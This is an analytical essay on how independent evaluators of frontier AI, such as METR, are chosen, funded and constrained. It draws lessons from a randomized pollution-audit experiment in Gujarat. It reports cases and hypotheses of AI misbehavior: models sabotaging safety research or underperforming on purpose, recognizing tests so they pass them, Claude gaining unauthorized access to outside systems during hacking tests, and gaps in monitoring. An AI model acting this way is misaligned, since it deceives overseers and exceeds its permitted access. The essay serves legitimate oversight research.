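The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and doesn't need customers or donors. It argues that outside evaluations are more legitimate when the evaluators have no conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to test. But a government can have its own interests, such as attracting AI companies. The institute also helps fund METR, so when a system card cites both, the two checks are not fully independent.

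The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, so being part of a government doesn't guarantee it access. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that the center is not independent of industry influence and notes that it describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

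Donors can have ties to developers too. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth. It estimates the total at up to $37.8 billion, based on reported ownership stakes. The pledge names no recipients, but the founders come from effective altruism, the charitable movement whose donors fund much AI safety research through Coefficient Giving. METR's rule would block a direct gift from them, but it is less clear how the rule would apply if they gave to a pooled fund that chose its own recipients. METR accepts money from such funds.

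Personal ties are harder to regulate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants' standards would probably require METR to recuse itself. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adds that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. Some evaluators will therefore be assessing former colleagues or possible future employers. None of this proves that any particular report was biased, but it is a reason to want evaluators from other backgrounds as well.

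### The developers' case for testing their own models

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, argues that internal teams have a deep understanding of their systems and development processes, and that outside assessments should add to internal work without replacing it. This argument is convincing for tests during development, because a company that finds a problem halfway through training can fix it before there is a finished model for anyone else to assess.

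Security is another good reason. The most informative version of a model to test is often the one without safeguards, which would also be the most useful to a criminal. A small evaluator that stored its files carelessly could cause the kind of harm it was testing for. The Forum therefore wants assessors to prove they can protect sensitive material before they receive it, and to receive only what they need.

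Qualified assessors are also scarce. A good test of biological risk, for example, needs people who understand both pathogens and how to get the most out of a language model. New test methods take time to develop, and repeating a developer's full set of tests can require a lot of computing power. The Forum adds that the field has no technical standards, so two outside assessments of the same model may not be comparable.

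The best argument for paying outside evaluators is that experts are scarce. A developer can hire a virologist for a month instead of employing specialists in every possible risk, and few virologists would do the work for free. OpenAI says it offers payment so that the field has enough money to last. If evaluators refused all payment from developers, they would depend even more on a handful of donors.

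These arguments are better reasons for testing internally than for relying on internal tests alone. Some of the knowledge gap exists because companies share so little, and more outside testers could build expertise if they had access. The Forum itself says that when outsiders repeat a developer's tests, they often find subtle but important problems, such as errors in the code or scores that change with small differences in wording.

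### The critics' case

Kalkar and colleagues object that developers largely control what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays, what becomes public and how the results are interpreted. An evaluator that sees only what the developer selects may do little more than approve the developer's claims. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in a larger role for independent evaluators, but the published contracts and survey answers support much of what they say.

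Gyges is more pessimistic about METR's role inside Anthropic, arguing that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Developers have changed other voluntary commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Evaluators' access also depends on a promise, and a company would be most tempted to withdraw it when the findings were bad.

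*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, written by someone worried about human extinction from AI, makes the more radical criticism that evaluations, a flagship project of the AI safety community, have ended up serving the corporations they were meant to restrain. A company can use a favorable outside report in its publicity, but without such reports the public would have only the company's word. The criticism therefore seems a better argument for changing the terms of the tests than for abandoning them.

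Researchers who work without a developer's invitation avoid most of these problems. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, calls in-house testing first-party, contracted testing second-party and independent testing third-party. By these definitions, much of what developers call third-party testing is second-party. *FLARE-AI* argues that independent researchers bring more people and perspectives, have no conflicts of interest, and can respond quickly when a new problem appears.

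Researchers who test a model without the developer's invitation have no contract to protect them. To find out whether a chatbot will help someone make a dangerous virus, a researcher has to ask for that help, which looks like misuse. Unless the developer has promised to protect good-faith research, it can close the researcher's account or threaten to sue, so a university team might reasonably choose a less risky topic. Uninvited researchers also usually can't test a model before its release or without its safeguards.

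### The restrictions that matter most

The developer's power to approve publication probably matters more to someone reading a system card than who paid for the tests, although payment gets the most attention. A reader who knows that the developer paid for a test can allow for that, but may never learn that a test took place if the developer blocked its results.

Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose one model in five has a serious flaw, and an evaluator finds such a flaw 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After one evaluator reports no flaw, the chance that the model has one is:

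(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 5%

Now suppose the developer hires five such evaluators, whose errors are independent, and publishes only one report that found nothing. If the model is flawed, the chance that at least one evaluator misses the flaw is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. The chance of a flaw after the published report is then:

(0.2 × 0.67) / (0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8) = 14%

The report is equally honest in both cases, but the risk is almost three times as high in the second. A confidentiality agreement that covers the evaluators' findings and the contract itself would make this hard to detect. Developers could remove most of the doubt, without revealing trade secrets, by naming everyone who tested a model and letting evaluators say when the company had blocked or cut their findings.

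The next most important detail is which version was tested. If outsiders tested an early version, their results may not apply to the model that customers get. If they tested only the version with safeguards, refusals may have lowered its scores. Short deadlines matter most when an evaluator finds nothing, because two weeks is rarely enough to rule out a flaw, even if it may be enough to find one.

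## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Before METR's team began working inside Anthropic in October 2026, three METR researchers had taken on the smaller job of reviewing part of the company's latest risk report, in which Anthropic assesses how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. Their review is the closest thing in AI to a clearinghouse review, because outsiders judged a developer's study of its own product. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

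### Anthropic's claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the dangers of misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The October review is about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. If Anthropic used such a model for safety research, for example, the model could do the work badly on purpose.

Anthropic published the report on August 14 and claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 15. It had rated the risk "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and it thought the evidence could still plausibly support that rating. The report focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and on Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release.

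The argument has eight claims, which in plainer words are:

1. The models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. It is very unlikely that a model is severely misaligned across the board without Anthropic knowing.
4. A model might be severely misaligned only in certain situations, which would be harder to discover, but the expected harm is low.
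5. Safeguards would probably prevent or limit a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. Safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to do so for the kind in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen.
8. The risk that someone deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

Anthropic gave four kinds of evidence for the third claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, a review of how it had trained the current models, and an alignment assessment, which tests how a model behaves. Anthropic said each made hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concluded that together they made it "very unlikely".

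That step is sound only if the four kinds of evidence are fairly independent. If each one halved the odds of hidden misalignment, four independent ones would cut the odds by a factor of 16. But a model could pass the current assessment by recognizing tests and behaving well in them, and earlier models could have passed theirs the same way, which would make the combined evidence much weaker. Anthropic listed this among the limitations of its analysis, acknowledging that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

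### What METR had to work with

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the employee-like access that METR received later, so, like clearinghouse reviewers, they were unlikely to catch a result that the developer had recorded wrongly.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After hearing the company's comments, METR made small changes, mostly to wording, and says none of its conclusions changed.

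Anthropic presumably paid nothing for the review, since METR refuses money from AI companies. METR's *Updates* page reports about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026.

### A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

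The reason for agreeing matters because capabilities change quickly. For a catastrophe of this kind, a model has to be misaligned, it has to be capable of causing the catastrophe, and the safeguards have to fail. Some made-up probabilities show what happens when the second condition does most of the work:

| | Strong evidence on alignment and safeguards | Weak evidence on both |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is misaligned | 5% | 50% |
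| Chance that safeguards fail | 20% | 80% |
| Risk if the chance that it is capable enough is 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.04% |
| Risk if that chance is 50% | 0.5% | 20% |

Both risks in the third row are small, so two people could agree that the risk is low while disagreeing about nearly everything else, which they could not do in the last row. Anthropic's claim described its models as of July 15. METR published its review 14 weeks later, after testing a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

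In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. METR agreed, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the claim because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

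Evidence from public use is useful, but it comes too late to help a company decide whether to release a model. It also provides little reassurance about an internal model like Model 2, which the public never uses.

In November METR, this time with far more access, reviewed another section of the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This is consistent with the October review, because a model can be good at research without being able to sabotage it unnoticed. But the November finding suggests that limited capabilities may not keep the risk low for long.

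### Evidence that the public could not see

METR read a version of the report with examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the full public version could therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

Anthropic has a fair reason for withholding some material. It says some details could help malicious actors or are commercially sensitive, and that it gives evaluators deep access so that they can share evidence and conclusions about what it can't publish. For example, a detailed account of gaps in monitoring should clearly stay private, at least until the company has closed them.

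Private information can also make a reviewer less worried. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, is an assessment of whether Opus 4.6 might take actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the five passages it had redacted from the public report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR thought the redactions were mostly reasonable and that the redacted text made little difference to its conclusions, but some of the answers changed its grades:

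- METR first saw a significant problem in how Anthropic had checked whether its training tasks rewarded power-seeking. After receiving more results, it downgraded the problem to a minor one, even though it also learned that the automated check had failed to run on 4% of the tasks.
- Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed. It told METR privately that this experiment had flaws and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.
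- METR dropped one objection entirely after Anthropic explained why its newer model refused less safety research.

METR disclosed all of this, which is much better than adjusting its grades silently. But readers still have to trust METR's judgment on whether the private explanations were good. The clearinghouse avoids this problem by refusing to count a result until its authors publish it.

Trusting an evaluator's judgment would be easier if the field had settled methods. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are none for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims on the subject are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outsiders can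 form their own views and tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

METR's November assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic fell well short of this because of Anthropic's heavy redactions. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it. A second opinion would be most useful on this kind of evidence.

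### Whether the reviews change anything

METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The first accompanied a trial run in October 2025, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, described as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own safety policy. The other four all appeared in 2026:

| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the claim | A main criticism or reservation |
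|---|---|---|---|
| March | Very low but not negligible risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Agreed | The model may have recognized tests, and there was little evidence on the limits of its abilities |
| May | Very low risk from Opus 4.6 automating research | Agreed | The staff survey was weak evidence |
| October | Low risk from misalignment | Agreed, as a best guess | The report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |
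| November | Low risk from automated research | Agreed | The models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

METR agreed with the main conclusion every time. Anthropic may have been right, or METR may be too reluctant to disagree. We can't tell which from the absence of a catastrophe, because even a risk ten times higher than Anthropic's estimate would probably not have caused one yet.

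The reviews seem to change what Anthropic writes. During the 2025 trial run, Anthropic revised its report and METR revised its review. For the March review, METR (2026) assessed a draft from February 11 and another from March 3, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the second. METR expected a similar update after its May review. But in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still thought that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, even allowing for the expected changes.

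The August report also reflects some of METR's criticisms. In March, METR had complained of very limited evidence on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself and warned that the model might differ too much from its predecessor for experience with earlier models to be very reassuring. In August, Anthropic opened its misalignment argument with the limits of the models' covert capabilities and devoted about nine pages to them, though it may have made this change for its own reasons. It still cited its experience with earlier models.

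Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides a clearer example. In July, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Preparing the evidence for an outsider exposed the gap before METR had analyzed anything.

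The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in January 2026, before METR reviewed the sabotage risk from that model in March. Anthropic did not find it until five months after the review. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, so the incident is not clear evidence of misalignment. But METR had suspected in March that Opus 4.6 might have misbehaved in ways nobody had detected, and the incident shows how easily a serious event can go unnoticed in the developer's own records.

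Anthropic does not appear to have published a direct reply to the October review. The closest thing to one is its announcement, five days before the review, that METR would get employee-like access. The terms also improved, since Anthropic could redact only non-public information from the November reviews. More access lets METR look for evidence that Anthropic did not think to include, though it would not by itself make Anthropic's evidence stronger.

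### Standards, second opinions and the duty to submit

The clearinghouse has numerical rules for attrition and for how closely two groups must match at the start, so two reviewers should usually reach the same rating. METR has no rules as exact as these. In its March review, it graded the reasoning and the information behind Anthropic's claims as "sufficient" or as having "significant" or "critical" issues. It found significant issues with the reasoning behind seven of 15 claims, but it agreed or mostly agreed with 14 of the claims and was uncertain about the other.

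Part of the explanation is that METR graded a problem as critical only if it made METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. Under that rule, a developer can offer very poor evidence and still avoid the worst grade if METR believes the conclusion for other reasons. The clearinghouse, by contrast, rates a study's design separately from whether the program works, so a badly designed trial of an excellent reading program still fails. METR's grades would be more informative if it judged the evidence as though it knew nothing else about the model. By that standard, the problems METR found in May would probably have been critical, since METR said the report's evidence alone would not have persuaded it.

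The October review also had no equivalent of the clearinghouse's second certified reviewer, since all three people who wrote it work for METR. Anthropic's August report included Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. That may have caught some errors, but Claude is the product whose safety is in question. A second outside organization reviewing the same documents could show how much the verdict depends on the reviewer.

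Anthropic arranged these reviews voluntarily. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust that helps govern the company may request an external review but had not done so. All five reviews of company risk reports on METR's list of updates concern Anthropic, so the developer that has submitted the most work to METR has also received the most public criticism of this kind. Education companies do not have to submit their studies to the clearinghouse either, but the clearinghouse can review any eligible published study without asking the company. METR could do the same with another developer's public risk report, but it would miss anything the developer had withheld, such as the kind of examples that changed METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring.

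## Who should choose and pay the evaluator

Anthropic invited METR to review its risk report, and a developer's invitation is usually the only way for an outsider to test an unreleased model. Some reformers want someone other than the developer to choose and pay the evaluator. The most direct evidence on whether that would help comes from a two-year experiment with auditors of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

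### The usual audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who should visit three times a year, sample the wastewater and smoke, and report the readings.

The rules for auditors were strict on paper. Each team needed four members with relevant science or engineering degrees, and the regulator recertified it every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

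Plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. The plants that reported a price had paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent other teams to take the same readings at some of the same plants. For particles in the smoke, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, including 73% that were only just within it (75–100% of the limit). The second teams found only 19% in that narrow band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

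### The reform and its effects

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 with the usual one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work, from money raised for the study.
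- Engineering colleges that could not audit these plants themselves repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later and without notice.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors became much more truthful, though not completely:

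| | Usual audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Particle readings just within the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just within the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |

Firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed one. So even if more honest firms volunteered for the reformed audits, that doesn't explain the result.

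About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of this gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

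The regulator's behavior probably explains this pattern. When it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Truthful reports therefore led to cleaner plants mainly where a bad report would have had serious consequences.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300. They caution that the effects might weaken over a longer period, for example if the recheck teams began to collude with the auditors.

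### Why the parts can't be separated

The researchers introduced the reform as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each part alone. Some parts also seem unlikely to work without the others. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody rechecked them. Even with rechecks, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business if plants chose who audited them. And auditors who were assigned to plants but paid too little could not afford to take the measurements.

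Some evidence hints at the separate effects. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the others, when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but every reformed plant's auditor became eligible for it at the same time, so another change that year could have caused the rise. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the usual system after one of their clients was rechecked.

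An AI policy that copies only one or two parts of the reform therefore can't count on the same results.

### The choices for AI

Proposals for AI differ in who picks the evaluator, where the money comes from and what a lenient evaluator has to lose:

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Source of the money | What a lenient evaluator risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hires an auditor | The developer | The developer | Its reputation |
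| Developers pay into a shared fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | Future work from the fund |
| The government tests models itself | The government | Taxpayers | Public criticism, if the results are public |
| The government licenses private verifiers | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Its license |
| An insurer assesses the risk | The insurer | The developer's premiums | Its own capital |

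### When the developer hires its auditor

On September 29, 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed a White House accord on AI with President Trump, in which the companies promised to hire their own auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

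In December the companies added dates to their pledges. They agreed to hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They will also aim for the board committee to meet by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

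The companies choose and hire the auditors, so they presumably pay them too. None of the dated commitments Stan lists involves publishing an auditor's findings. According to *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece by Avani Desai (2026), the accord also does not define independence or specify who is qualified to do the work or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different levels of rigor. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is a good one.

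This arrangement is close to the usual system in Gujarat, and in some ways weaker. The Gujarat auditors needed certification, and the regulator could close a plant that failed its audit. The accord, by contrast, creates no new legal requirements. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

AI auditors may have more reason to protect their reputations than auditors of textile plants, since there are few of them and their work attracts more attention. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in a market with few firms, but they think American experience suggests that regulatory oversight is still needed.

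### Europe's code and the evaluators' own standards

The European Union's code of practice for AI developers goes further than the accord. It specifies when developers need an independent assessment, as *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes. Signatories find the evaluators themselves and bear at least part of the cost, because they have to supply the access and resources.

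The code makes exceptions for models proven as safe as another model and for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. These exceptions could matter as much as the code's requirements. In Gujarat, roughly 30% of the plants in the study submitted no audit in a given year, usually claiming they weren't eligible, and the reform did not change this. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the usual system, especially dirty plants were avoiding audits. Someone other than the developer should therefore check claims for exemption.

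Evaluators could supplement the code with their own standards, such as their proposed minimum conditions and METR's refusal to take money from AI companies. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. Desai also warns against letting a firm judge controls that it helped design. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

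These standards would remove some obvious conflicts of interest, and a developer could adopt them immediately. But the Gujarat auditors also had to follow rules on qualifications and rotation, and many still falsified their readings. An evaluator with no shares in the developer and no consulting contract with it can still hope to be hired again.

### A fund that assigns evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Koivula works at the Future of Life Institute and Tlaie at SaferAI, which develops ways to measure AI risks. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI:

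- a company investing $19 billion would pay $9.5 million
- a company investing $100 billion would pay $50 million

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications, approve evaluation methods and rotate evaluators after a set period. Evaluators would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

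This plan includes two parts of the Gujarat reform, outside assignment and central payment, but the assignment doesn't have to be random. It does not include random rechecks or pay for accuracy. Koivula and Tlaie support the "four-eyes principle", under which two people must approve a decision, but a second person who reads the same evidence might not notice that it was wrong.

The fund's main weakness is that it would depend on money from the companies it assesses. The money in Gujarat's central pool was raised for the study, so the plants could not threaten to stop contributing. Koivula and Tlaie want the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. If the fund depends on voluntary payments from the whole industry, the people running it might avoid favoring one company but still be reluctant to upset all of them. A compulsory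 levy would solve much of this problem.

Random assignment would also be harder in AI. The experiment's sample included 42 audit firms in the first year, and more firms wanted the reformed work than the researchers could use. A fund looking for experts in both pathogens and language models might find only two or three suitable teams, some of them with friends at the developer. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company trains and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for similar situations, such as a financial auditor learning a client's books.

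### Government testers and licensed verifiers

A government that tests models itself doesn't need the developer's business. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework with classified benchmarking and up to 30 days of government access, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

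The public may not learn much from these tests. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House planned to share the framework only with selected companies. There are good reasons to keep some tests secret, since a published test of hacking ability could help hackers and would be easier for developers to train on. But if the rules are secret too, outsiders can't tell whether the government applies them fairly.

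The government can also have a stake in the result. In May, Insurance Journal (2026) suggested that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over whether it could legally declare the company a supply-chain risk might complicate any agreement to test Anthropic's models. A government can also cut funding for its own reviewers, as happened to the What Works Clearinghouse in 2025. Government inspections can be ineffective too. In Gujarat, the High Court introduced private audits after the state's own inspections had apparently failed to enforce the pollution standards.

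The alternative is to license private organizations. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes several such proposals. The government would set safety goals and license "independent verification organizations", which would compete to certify developers. Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", Dean Ball has argued for a version called "private governance", and the nonprofit Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand AI better than a government agency could and can update standards faster.

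Lawmakers have begun to act on the idea:

- Connecticut passed a law in 2026 for a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers.
- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, which would report to federal overseers.
- Virginia told a state commission to study the model.
- California's SB 813, which would have given certified developers a shield from some lawsuits, failed.

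According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, Fathom wants courts to presume that a certified developer met a heightened standard of care, unless someone shows otherwise. That presumption would encourage developers to seek certification, but it would also give them more reason to prefer a lenient verifier.

LawAI objects that, under these proposals, developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers. The Gujarat results support this objection, since the state had already certified the auditors who misreported pollution. The threat of losing a license deters misreporting only if someone is likely to discover it.

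This flaw would be fairly easy to fix. A government that licenses verifiers already has a list of qualified organizations, so it could assign them to developers and pay them from a compulsory fee. Each developer would still deal with a private expert but could not dismiss one for being strict.

### Insurers with their own money at stake

LawAI prefers mandatory liability insurance. If an insurer has to pay for the harm a model causes, it has a reason to assess the model accurately and charge more for a dangerous one. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the risk would lose money.

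Insurers have sometimes made their customers safer. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) cites a fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment. An insurer can also have more reason than its customers to invest in safety. LawAI explains in a separate post that a fire-resistant house also protects its neighbors. A company that insures the whole street has reason to pay for that added protection, while the owner of the house has little.

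The risk of an AI catastrophe is much harder to price than the risk of a house fire. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are. Some would rather avoid the risk altogether. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

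An insurer's losses are also capped. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and its policy pays out at most $1 billion:

- expected damage to everyone: $100 billion / 1,000 = $100 million a year
- expected cost to the insurer: $1 billion / 1,000 = $1 million a year

The insurer would bear only 1% of the expected damage, so it would have far too little reason to prevent that damage. CSIS recommends preparing a federal backstop, modeled on the one for nuclear accidents, for losses that the private market can't absorb. This would help victims but would not increase the insurer's own losses.

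Catastrophe bonds could put more private money at risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that the developer would pay investors regularly, while a separate legal entity held their money as collateral. If a catastrophe met a definition agreed in advance, the investors would lose some or all of that money. Regulators could require such bonds as a condition of a license. The definition would be hard to write, because the worst accident might be one that nobody had thought to include.

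Having capital at stake rewards an insurer for accuracy, as the fourth part of the Gujarat reform rewarded auditors, but the feedback would be much slower. An auditor in Gujarat could be contradicted within days. An insurer that put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.5%, when it was really 2%, would still have an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of going ten years without a claim, and might undercut more careful insurers throughout.

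### Rechecking a safety claim

In Gujarat, a second team could go to the same pipe or chimney, use the same method and compare its reading with a legal limit. Some AI results are just as easy to recheck, and in one respect easier, because a plant's pollution changes from day to day while a stored version of a model stays the same. The model's answers vary from run to run, but a second evaluator can repeat a question until the average is reliable. The developer would have to keep every version the first evaluator tested, including any without safeguards, and let the second evaluator use it.

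It is much harder to recheck a claim that a model poses low risk, because no instrument measures that risk. In October, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the company's evidence far from adequate. If a second reviewer had disagreed with METR, that alone would not have shown which was wrong. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be risky here, because if accuracy were judged by agreement with other evaluators, the payment could discourage an evaluator who notices something new.

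Unannounced checks also work better on factories than on AI models. Auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters that day and switch them off afterwards. The rechecks were unannounced. A model may recognize a test from its content even if the evaluator gave the company no warning. The closest equivalent to an unannounced visit is probably to examine records of ordinary use of the model, but the developer holds those records.

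Rechecks would also have to be more frequent for AI evaluations than for Gujarat's audits. If an auditor in Gujarat falsified ten readings and each had an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance that at least one would be rechecked was 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that wrote two misleading reports a year would have only a 36% chance of having at least one rechecked that year. Because there are so few important models, whoever pays the evaluators could reasonably recheck part of every report.

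Evaluators could also be tested. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which the person paying an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a fund or government agency could ask a developer to train a hidden flaw into a copy of a model and mix that copy in with the ordinary ones. The evaluation would then have a known right answer, and evaluators could earn a bonus for finding it.

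Measuring an evaluator's skill precisely would take many such tests. If an evaluator found eight of ten planted flaws, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. Still, an evaluator that missed most of the planted flaws would give little reassurance if it found nothing in a real model.

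## How to weigh a safety evaluation its developer ran or paid for

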